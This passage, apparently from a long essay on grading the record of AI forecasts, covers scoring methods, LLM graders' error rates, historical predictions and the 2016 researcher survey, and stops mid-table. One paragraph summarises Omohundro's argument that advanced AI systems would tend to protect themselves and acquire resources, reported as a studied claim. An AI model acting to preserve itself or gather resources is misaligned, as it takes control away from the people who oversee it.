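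The best evidence comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web to settle 1,499 questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 took part in the 131 cases where they disagreed. An expert then checked a random 100 by hand and found four errors, which implies an error rate of about 5 percent (plausible range 1.6 to 9.8 percent). Two were wrong answers, one in each direction. In the other two, the system answered a question it should have thrown out because the required data didn't exist. The Gemini agents on their own would not have thrown out any questions, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking the source.

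Old predictions about AI would probably produce more errors, because the researchers kept only questions that a model judged easy to settle automatically, and a sentence from a 1965 paper hasn't been screened that way. Even a 5 percent error rate can distort a record when few of the predicted things have happened. Suppose AI has done 10 of 100 predicted things, and the grader wrongly marks 5 percent of those 10 as not done and 5 percent of the other 90 as done. The record will then show about 14 done on average.

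Models also differ in how they use partial verdicts. *Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact checks*, a fact-checking company's comparison of several models, found that any two gave the same verdict on only 53 to 75 percent of claims, with the highest agreement between two versions of the same Gemini model. Gemini models rated 94 to 97 percent of claims "true" or "false", while Claude often chose the categories in between. The number of "partly right" predictions in a record could therefore depend heavily on which model graded it. Disagreement can be even wider when the definition calls for judgment. In *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, a forum post, five automated raters applied one definition to the same 100 scenes from stories and found 0, 1, 40, 72 and 78 examples, while a human found nine.

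Using language models to grade predictions about AI can be circular. If a skeptic is right that language models can't reliably check facts, then a language model can't reliably grade that claim. davegoldblatt graded Marcus's claims with separate pipelines built on Claude and ChatGPT, which helps catch errors specific to one model but not errors they share. The models' makers also have a commercial interest in how such claims turn out.

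Famous predictions are a particular problem because the models were trained on what people later wrote about them. In a later version of the fact-checking comparison, Lenz chose recent claims that the models were unlikely to have seen judged. A record of past predictions can't do that, but its compilers can have the model quote its evidence and have a person check the quotations.

For many records, people can do all the grading. The expert who checked the 100 questions took an average of 13 minutes per question, so 200 entries would take one grader about 43 hours. For larger records, people can check separate random samples of the optimists' and the skeptics' claims to see whether the model's grading errors favor one side.

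### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Once the outcomes are settled, the compiler can average the Brier scores of all N forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 90, 60 and 20 percent, and only the first happens. The forecaster's Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 3 ≈ 0.14. Levermore (2023) calculated a score of 0.21 for the researchers surveyed in 2016, and compared it with 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time and about 0.33 for choosing probabilities at random.

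The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it didn't

With the logarithmic score, results closer to zero are better. A person who says 90 percent scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. Saying 99 percent improves the first score only to −0.01 and worsens the second to −4.61. The Brier score penalizes the same overconfidence far less, rising only from 0.81 to 0.98 for the failed forecast.

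That difference affects people who say "never". Taken literally, "never" means a probability of zero, and if the event happens the log score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset. The compiler therefore has to choose a minimum probability to assign to "never". A minimum of 1 percent gives a score of −4.61 and a minimum of 5 percent gives −3.00, so the choice could change a skeptic's ranking. An optimist who says "certainly" should get the same minimum for the chance that the event doesn't happen.

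To measure calibration, the compiler groups forecasts with similar probabilities and calculates, for each group k of size nₖ, the gap between its average probability p̄ₖ and the share of its events that happened, ōₖ:

Calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (p̄ₖ − ōₖ)²

In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book*, Tetlock said that when his experts were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time. Suppose an AI forecaster gives ten predictions 90 percent, of which seven come true, and another ten 30 percent, of which three come true. Each group is half the total, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.02.

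Good calibration alone doesn't make a good forecaster. Ten of those 20 events happened, so somebody who said 50 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. That person's Brier score would be 0.25, which is worse than the 0.23 of the overconfident forecaster, who at least knew which events were likelier.

None of these scores gives the direction of error, which the compiler can find by subtracting the share of events that happened from the average stated probability. The overconfident forecaster's average was 60 percent and 50 percent of the events happened, so the forecaster overshot by 10 points. This works only if "yes" always means more AI progress, so the compiler has to reverse a question like "Will AI fail to do X?" before including it.

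### Scoring numbers and dates

Some forecasters give a range for a number, such as next year's best score on a benchmark. The outcome percentile is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay at or below the actual result x:

Outcome percentile = P(X ≤ x)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that the best score will be 40 or less, a 50 percent chance of 60 or less, and a 90 percent chance of 80 or less. If the actual score is 80, the result falls at the 90th percentile of the forecast. One such result is little evidence of bias, but over many questions an unbiased forecaster's results should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If ten independent results all fell above the 50th percentile, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because an unbiased forecaster would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them.

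Results that cluster near the top of a forecaster's ranges are a sign that the forecaster underestimated progress, and results near the bottom are a sign that they overestimated it. If results pile up at both ends, the ranges were too narrow but didn't lean in either direction. Questions on which a lower number means more progress, such as an error rate or an arrival date, need reversing first.

A forecaster can be biased on every kind of question and appear unbiased overall. Suppose that the results of ten questions about test scores fall, on average, at the 75th percentile of the forecaster's distributions, and that the results of ten about computing power fall at the 25th. The average for all 20 is the 50th, which suggests no bias. Prieto found this cancellation on Metaculus. A compiler should therefore publish the results for each kind of question before combining them, and should choose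 the kinds before seeing the results.

For forecasts of when something will happen, the compiler can calculate a signed timing error:

Timing error = ln(actual years ÷ predicted years)

A positive error means that the event came later than predicted (an overshoot), and a negative error means that it came earlier (an undershoot). With the logarithm, taking twice as long as predicted and taking half as long are equal and opposite errors. They would not be with plain subtraction, because an event predicted in ten years can be at most ten years early but any number of years late.

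| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | ln 4 = +1.39 |
| Turing, 1950: success at the imitation game | 50 years | about 75 years | ln 1.5 = +0.41 |
| Researchers, 2016: simple sorting programs | 10 years | 5 years | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

The average of the three is +0.37, so the events took about 1.4 times as long as predicted. These are well-known examples, so we can't use the average to judge forecasters in general.

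The measure also separates inaccuracy from bias. Suppose a forecaster predicts that two things will each take ten years, and one takes five while the other takes twenty. The errors are −0.69 and +0.69, which average to zero, so the forecasts show no bias in either direction. But both were off by a factor of two. A record should therefore include the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, next to the signed average.

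A forecast that AI will do something "by 2030" is correct if it happens in 2027, so such forecasts produce timing errors only when the event comes late. Mixing them with other forecasts would make everyone look too optimistic. If a ten-year forecast is still unmet after fifteen years, its error is at least ln 1.5, or about +0.41, and that minimum grows until the event happens. The forecast belongs in the calculation as a censored case.

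### Comparing forecasts with simple rules

A hit rate means little without a baseline, the score that a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. Suppose that AI does 10 of 100 listed tasks in a year. A skeptic who said it would do none of them is right 90 percent of the time, but so is the rule "no change", which anyone can apply without knowing about AI. An optimist names 20 tasks, and AI does eight of them. Counting the 78 tasks that the optimist correctly left out, the optimist's hit rate is 86 percent, lower than the skeptic's. But AI did 40 percent of the tasks the optimist named, compared with 10 percent of the full list.

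For probabilities, a skill score shows the improvement over the baseline:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

The Gemini agents settled 1,499 questions, about 29 percent of them as yes. Metaculus's yes-or-no questions come out yes about 30 percent of the time, and a forecaster who gave every question that probability would have scored about 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts scored 0.134, so its skill was 1 − 0.134/0.207 ≈ 0.35. If the baseline had instead been a forecaster who said 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25, its skill would have looked higher, at 0.46.

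For numerical forecasts, the usual baselines are "no change" and "continue the trend". Suppose the best scores on a test in the last three years were 20, 30 and 40. For next year, "no change" gives 40 and "continue the trend" gives 50. If a forecaster predicts 45 and the result is 52, the forecaster's error is 7, which is smaller than the "no change" error of 12 but larger than the trend's error of 2. The compiler has to decide in advance how many past years to use, because different periods can give different trends, and has to cap the trend at the test's maximum score.

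Tetlock's experts assigned too much probability to change, and Collins reports that simple rules that extended the recent past beat them. The experts barely outperformed giving each of the three outcomes an equal chance, a strategy that Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Collins relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's questions were hard and offered only plausible answers, so the experts had no chance to show that they could rule out absurd ones. Tetlock rejects the idea that experts are useless. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, published by Effective Altruism, he says only that they struggle to beat simple rules on some kinds of question.

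Political experts may not resemble AI researchers, and the right baseline may differ between the two fields. Governments often stay in power, so a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat in politics. Scores on AI benchmarks have tended to rise, so a forecaster can beat "no change" just by expecting some improvement. A forecast that extends the past trend is harder to beat.

### How little a short record can show

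Most records have too few settled entries to support a precise rate. AI Forecast Ledger had one hit and four misses by September 2026, a hit rate of 20 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit such a result reasonably well. The Wilson formula works for small samples, with p as the observed rate, n as the number of entries and z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

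If a forecaster gets one of five predictions right, the 95 percent Wilson interval for their true hit rate runs from 4 to 62 percent, so they could be nearly always wrong or right more often than not. The State of AI Report, with 33 full hits in 69 predictions, has a narrower interval of 36 to 59 percent.

Bias is harder to establish than a hit rate, because only the errors show its direction. Suppose a record has 50 settled predictions, of which 30 were correct, 13 were overshoots and 7 were undershoots. Overshoots make up 65 percent of the errors, but the 95 percent confidence interval is 43 to 82 percent, so forecasters who err equally in both directions could easily have produced that record. Calibration needs even more entries, because the compiler has to group them by stated probability. Levermore had only one forecast above 90 percent, so the hit rate for that group could only be 0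 or 100 percent.

The formula also assumes that the entries are independent, but one new model can settle many of them at once. A common correction divides the number of entries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of entries in each cluster and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 40 entries in clusters of eight and ρ = 0.3, the record is about as informative as 13 independent entries. Estimating a share near 50 percent to within ten percentage points takes about 96 independent entries.

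## Collections of AI predictions from 1950 to 2015

The most quoted early forecasts about AI, including the one about a chess champion, come from an after-dinner speech that Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, called its content a joint product, so a record should list the speech's four ten-year forecasts under both names.

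| Forecast for 1967 | When it happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997 | Overshoot |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a lenient reading, 2026 on a strict one | Overshoot |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | Disputed, possibly 1962 | Depends on the reading |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about what programs are like | Not yet | Overshoot |

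For the theorem, the year is 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that was little known outside the field. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is important, although a person had proposed it in 1859.

The music forecast is the hardest to grade. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to work out the notes of several pieces that ensembles still perform. But he had written the program's rules and revised its output, so a strict grader would say Xenakis wrote the music. For the psychology forecast, a lenient grader could count any theory that treats the mind as processing information. Such theories were spreading by 1967 but were still far from a majority in the field.

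The three clear misses aren't independent, since the same two men made them for similar reasons. According to Muehlhauser, some early researchers thought that whoever understood great chess would understand intelligence in general. That assumption was further off than the chess forecast, because the computer that eventually beat the world champion could do almost nothing else.

### What other people believed at the time

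Prominent optimists didn't persuade everybody. Muehlhauser describes a 1961 panel at which John McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Marvin Minsky then offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read print faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

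Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cautious than Minsky and made a forecast that can be graded. In 1963 he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from imitating the brain's nerve cells "within the next decade or two", unless neurophysiology produced a real breakthrough. He was right, since neural networks, the programs that later grew out of that idea, had produced nothing spectacular by 1983.

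I. J. Good's later forecasts show how an optimist's predicted dates can slip. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be able to take on the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his predicted date moved 16 years later, and both forecasts were too optimistic.

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is the poll in Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*. The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 63 of whom answered the question about adult-level intelligence.

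| Answer in 1972 | People | Share | Grade at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | Overshoot |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% | Overshoot |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% | Overshoot, unless the grader allows for near misses |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% | Correct |

The largest group was right, since no machine had reached human level by 2022, the year implied by the fifty-year answers. Mullins's rule allows an error of 30 percent of the horizon, so the fifty-year answers would still count as successes if human-level AI arrives by 2037.

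Once 2022 had passed, the poll's answer of "more than 50 years" could no longer be shown to be too early, because it has no upper limit. Someone who expected to wait a thousand years therefore gets the same grade as someone who expected to wait sixty. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* adds that people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to fifty.

Little else is known about the method. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* doesn't establish whether Michie ran the poll himself, and the researchers polled apparently didn't state how confident they were. Michie thought there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and presented the answers as samples of subjective opinion.

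Many researchers had also been disappointed by the time of the 1972 poll, so their answers may be more cautious than those they would have given in 1960, when the famous optimists were making their forecasts. The poll does show that the optimists were in the minority by 1972.

### The Lighthill report and Dreyfus

In the same year the British government's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI research. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described his report as a personal view formed over two months. The council published it in 1973 with comments from other scientists, including Michie. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the report formed the basis for ending government support for AI research at all but two British universities.

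Most of Lighthill's report describes past failures. For example, he wrote that the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". That is a judgment about spending before 1972, so the dictation software sold in the late 1990s doesn't refute it. Some of his other statements are forecasts or close to forecasts.

| Lighthill's view in 1972 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
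| Reading handwriting appears "completely out of reach" | In the 1990s software began reading handwritten amounts on millions of bank checks a day | No deadline; overtaken after about 25 years |
| Research results "augur badly" for commercially valuable translation programs | The European Commission adopted a program called Systran in 1976, and Google offered free online translation from 2006 | Undershoot, though vaguely worded |
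| It is unrealistic to expect general learning systems with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century | None existed by 2000 | Correct |
| Over 25 years, AI will split into specialties tied to the fields that use them | Specialties did drift apart, but AI survived as a field | Partly right |

Lighthill presented the forecast about general learning systems as the general conclusion of people who had studied the research. It is the only forecast in the table that names both a capability and a deadline, and it came true with twenty years to spare. He also quoted letters from more optimistic scientists he respected, who thought that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Neither happened by those dates.

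His predictions did badly where he assumed a current difficulty would last, as with handwriting. He also refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so it would be unfair to judge his predictions by the language models of the 2020s.

Apart from his disputed remarks on chess, Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report that computers couldn't cope with the ambiguity of human language or with people's use of context. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh credit him with describing a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade as well, and it did. They think he pushed his conclusions too far when he wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly toward building intelligent machines with the computers of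 the day.

His claim about language stood for a long time. Michie illustrates the problem with two sentences about councilmen who refuse some women a permit to demonstrate. In one, "they" feared violence, and in the other, "they" advocated revolution. A reader needs to know something about politics to work out who "they" are. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which relies on wordplay, and in 2019 language models solved about 90 percent of a standard set of pronoun puzzles like Michie's. A compiler who checked the claim at fixed ages of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years would have recorded it as still standing each time, but after 54 years it would have been very hard to defend.

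How wrong Dreyfus was depends on what he meant by a "digital computer". Muehlhauser reads him as meaning a computer running the hand-written symbolic rules of the 1960s, and judges his critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. On that reading, language models don't refute him, because they learned from enormous amounts of text. But he was still wrong about chess, because the program that won in 1997 relied on searching ahead and on hand-written rules. Armstrong and colleagues take the stricter view that his 1965 words suggest a limit on AI in general, and that graders should ignore later reinterpretations.

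### Five predictions chosen for their fame

Armstrong and colleagues examined Dreyfus as one of five case studies. Another was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name. Its organizers, among them McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, thought ten people could make a "significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues call this prediction very wrong, but also the most reliable estimate anyone could have found at the time. The organizers knew computing better than almost anyone, had broken the problem into parts, and had often succeeded by starting with simple models.

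However, the proposal predicted a significant advance on only "one or more" of the problems. Newell and Simon brought to the workshop a program that could prove theorems in logic, and a lenient grader could count that as a success. The larger hope behind the proposal was not fulfilled. McCarthy said decades later that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than he had thought.

The philosopher John Searle is a stranger choice, because his argument puts no limit on what computers can do. In 1980 he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer could likewise behave exactly like a person and understand nothing. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless extracted forecasts from the intuitions behind the argument, including that projects using brain-like components would be more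 likely to succeed than others. They did not judge whether this forecast was right, and it has since become harder to grade. Today's leading systems are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, but they run as software on ordinary chips, so Searle's supporters and critics could each claim the result.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues found strong support for the claim that a typical design *could* behave this way, but thought that claiming it very likely *would* do so required further assumptions. The fifth case was a set of forecasts by Ray Kurzweil, which need to be graded one by one.

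Armstrong and colleagues can be criticized for choosing these predictions because they were famous. Their most striking lesson comes from comparing two of them. The Dartmouth experts should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider with no training in the field, but Dreyfus was closer to the truth. Predictions often become famous because they were surprisingly wrong or surprisingly right, so a sample of famous ones will contain too many surprising results like this one.

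Muehlhauser came across a less successful outsider, the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic made machine intelligence impossible. Taube seemed to think that machines couldn't learn, though he admitted that some programs already learned to play games. If Armstrong and colleagues had used him as their case study of an outsider, outsiders would have looked foolish. They do warn that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong. Their five cases help show how to interpret a prediction, but they can't show how often outsiders predict better than experts.

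### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) gathered by searching the literature from 1950 onward. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given for a 50 percent chance, and the median member's answer for a group of experts. When a prediction concerned something slightly below or far above human level and gave no other date, he used its date unchanged. He had to guess at the meaning of some phrases, such as "within thirty years," which can be a deadline thirty years away or a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong notes that the list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in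 2207, which he no longer believed.

AI Impacts interpreted the same kinds of statement differently from Armstrong. It recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which it implied the opposite. A statement that AI won't exist by 2080 gives only the second year, so it gets no arrival date. In AI Impacts' edited collection of 65 predictions, the medians for the two years were 2037 and 2033. Armstrong's method gave a median of 2030 for the same predictions, up to seven years earlier.

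The 95 predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about how people choose a date.

According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala estimated the year the person would die and subtracted it from the year the person predicted AI would arrive. Only 12 predictions, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the person's expected death. If the differences had been spread evenly over thirty years on either side, about 17 percent would have fallen in that range, so the law has little support. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was.

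The other theory is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which is soon enough to attract interest but too far off for the prediction to be refuted during their careers. The predictions fit this theory better. Of the 62 predictions by people Armstrong and Sotala labeled experts, 21 (34 percent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39 percent).

Predictions can cluster at twenty years away even if people aren't choosing a convenient date. Suppose somebody thinks human-level AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year. Whether they make a prediction in 1980 or 2010, they would give it about a half chance of arriving within the next twenty years. They could consistently predict "twenty years" both times, although this would mean they had learned nothing from thirty years of research about how close AI was. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*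 (2015) finds weak evidence that predictions cluster at twenty years and little evidence that bias causes the clustering.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012. All 15 had to be wrong because nobody had built a human-level AI, so they can't show whether the 95 predictions as a group tended to be too early or too late. About half of the 95 are still open.

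Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody gets feedback on the date of an invention that doesn't exist yet. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress through steady effort, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs new ideas. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, though they suggested its age hinted that a proof probably wasn't close.

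### The misread column

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from everyone else. It had a column called "expert authority", with 62 entries marked, the same as the number of supposed experts. That column recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, and it included both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought.

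So the paper compared predictions based on unexplained expert opinion with all the others. Five people, including Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was grouped with the non-experts, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed article about Minsky, was grouped with the experts.

Armstrong then recalculated the results using AI Impacts' groups. The table combines his shares with the medians that AI Impacts found for predictions made since 2000.

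| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups now look quite different, although the medians for futurists and for others each come from only six people. The futurists' dates are closer to those of AGI researchers than to those of other AI researchers.

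Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the broader conclusion survived because experts still disagreed widely, many predictions had failed, and research on expertise gave reasons for doubt. The disagreement is the strongest point, because dates that differ by fifty years can't all be nearly right. But it is evidence against the reliability of individual forecasters, and AI Impacts points out that the forecasts taken together may still be informative even if most are decades off.

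### Who made the predictions

Even a correct analysis of the collection would describe an unusual group of people. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' version by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser lists 29 remaining predictions, which would bring the total to 75. If the correct number is 19, the total is 65 and the three groups supplied about 70 percent of the predictions, as he states.

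Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched estimates of the brain's. Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades, partly because the failure of the early forecasts had made them careful.

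A fair record should count the disappointment that followed the 1980s AI boom against forecasts about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. Companies were spending heavily on these programs, and one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The hype was mostly about such products, and researchers themselves warned against it. At a 1984 panel, the AI scientist Drew McDermott urged colleagues to prevent an "AI winter", a collapse that would follow if expectations rose too high. Hardly anyone predicted human-level AI during the boom, so a compiler should not enter the disappointment as another failed prediction of it.

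The collection's makeup partly reflects how it was assembled. MIRI commissioned it, had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and was co-founded by one of the 1990s futurists. While reading for his own study, Muehlhauser found several forecasts that qualified for the collection but weren't in it. He suspects that searchers from other communities, such as machine learning, might have found a fairly different set.

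## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can include researchers who have never published a date for human-level AI, whereas Armstrong and Sotala could study only people who had. A 2016 survey is the most useful for a fair record because it covered tasks narrow enough to grade and ten years have now passed.

### What the 2016 survey asked

Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The team asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full questions and median answers.

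The team asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half the respondents got a "which year" version, which asked how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that the task was feasible. The other half got a "what probability" version, which asked for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

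Each person answered questions about four random tasks. With 352 people, 32 tasks and two versions, there were at most about 22 answers per task and version, so every median comes from a small group. Random assignment also meant that a translation specialist might have had to make predictions about poker.

In the "which year" version, respondents gave 28 of the 32 tasks an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions were translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text (20 years), writing a best-selling novel or story (30 years), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest (35 years), and routinely proving new theorems (50 years).

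### Levermore's grades in 2023

Levermore graded the "which year" answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, he compared the number of tasks the researchers had expected to become feasible within five and a half years with the number publicly achieved by the time he wrote. He judged that 10 tasks had been achieved, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, compared with about 9 expected.

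The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore then tested whether the dates were too early or too late overall. Multiplying the time until each date by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

The score of 0.21 is respectable but not impressive, since giving every task a 31 percent chance, the share that came true, would have scored the same. Levermore acknowledges that his method partly explains the result. He rounded each probability down to the nearest one in the survey, so a task with a 10 percent chance at three years and a 50 percent chance at ten counted as 10 percent. Six tasks that he entered at 10 percent came true, and they account for about 70 percent of the total penalty.

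Readers disputed several grades. One thought ChatGPT already translated well enough to pass, and another argued that the Python task required a system to work out a sorting method from examples, which would rule out a language model that had seen such programs in training. Others were surprised that Levermore had graded the high-school essay task as unmet. Changing a single grade can shift the Brier score noticeably. It rises to 0.24 if the essay task counts as met and falls to 0.19 if the Python task counts as unmet.

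Levermore warned that labs might have done more in private, and that accuracy over six years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty. He also thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

### The same tasks in December 2026

The grades below are new, not taken from Levermore or the survey team, and no second grader has checked them. "Met" means a well-known public result fits the survey's wording. "Arguable" means the answer depends on how strictly you read the wording or the evidence. "Not shown" means no well-known result fits, although a lab might manage the task within a year if it tried, which would make it feasible under the survey's definition. The two columns of numbers show the median answers to the two versions of the question.

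The first table covers mental tasks other than playing games.

| Task | Years to an even chance | Chance within 10 years | What has happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 20 | 20% | Models have learned a rare language from a grammar book, which is more help than the task allows | Not shown |
| Translate speech after learning only from subtitled films | 10 | 30% | Speech translators learn from captioned recordings, but from much else too | Arguable |
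| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 | 50% | Chatbots do this for most major languages | Met |
| Handle bank calls as well as human operators | 6 | 40% | Companies use voice agents, but whether they annoy customers more is disputed | Arguable |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 50% | Levermore already counted this | Met |
| Recognize an object after one labeled image | 8 | 25% | Models often can, but matching people in all settings is a high bar | Arguable |
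| Rebuild a filmed scene in 3D and show it from a new angle | 10 | 50% | Programs do this from ordinary video | Met |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise like a typical person | 10 | 65% | OpenAI's Whisper came close to professionals in 2022, and later systems are better | Met |
| Read aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 10 | 50% | Cloned voices often fool ordinary listeners; experts are a harder test | Arguable |
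| Routinely think up and prove publishable theorems | 50 | 5% | AI has proved famous theorems, but people chose which ones | Arguable |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 5% | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best student scored 90 | Met |
| Learn to sort very long lists without being given the method | 5 | 50% | The program Levermore relied on may have had too much human design | Arguable |
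| Write simple Python programs | 10 | 50% | Code-writing models did this in 2021 | Met |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 5 | 50% | Chatbots with web search do this | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 10 | 50% | Same | Met |
| Give good answers where no definite answer exists | 10 | 40% | Same | Met |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 7 | 25% | Chatbots have done this since 2023 | Met |
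| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% | AI songs reached genre charts in 2025; "good enough" is a matter of taste | Arguable |
| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 10 | 60% | Imitations have fooled many listeners, often with human help | Arguable |
| Write a best-selling novel or story | 30 | 1% | No clear case | Not shown |
| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well | 10 | 30% | Chatbots explain fluently, but perhaps not the machine's real reasons | Arguable |
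| Work out the equations of a virtual world by experiment | 10 | 20% | AI agents can do this in simple worlds | Arguable |

The survey also had seven game-playing tasks.

| Task | Years to an even chance | Chance within 10 years | What has happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | 8.5 | 10% | Champion programs have needed millions of games | Not shown |
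| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 5 | 70% | AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of players in 2019, but not the very best | Not shown |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 10 | 25% | No clear case covering difficult games | Not shown |
| Beat the best humans on new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 90% | Leading labs have shown little interest | Not shown |
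| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 10 | 50% | Agent57 beat the standard human scores on 57 games in 2020, but Atari made many more | Arguable |
| Beat novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | 40% | EfficientZero beat typical human scores in 2021 after two hours | Not shown |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 70% | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | Met |

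Only three tasks need a robot body.

| Task | Years to an even chance | Chance within 10 years | What has happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
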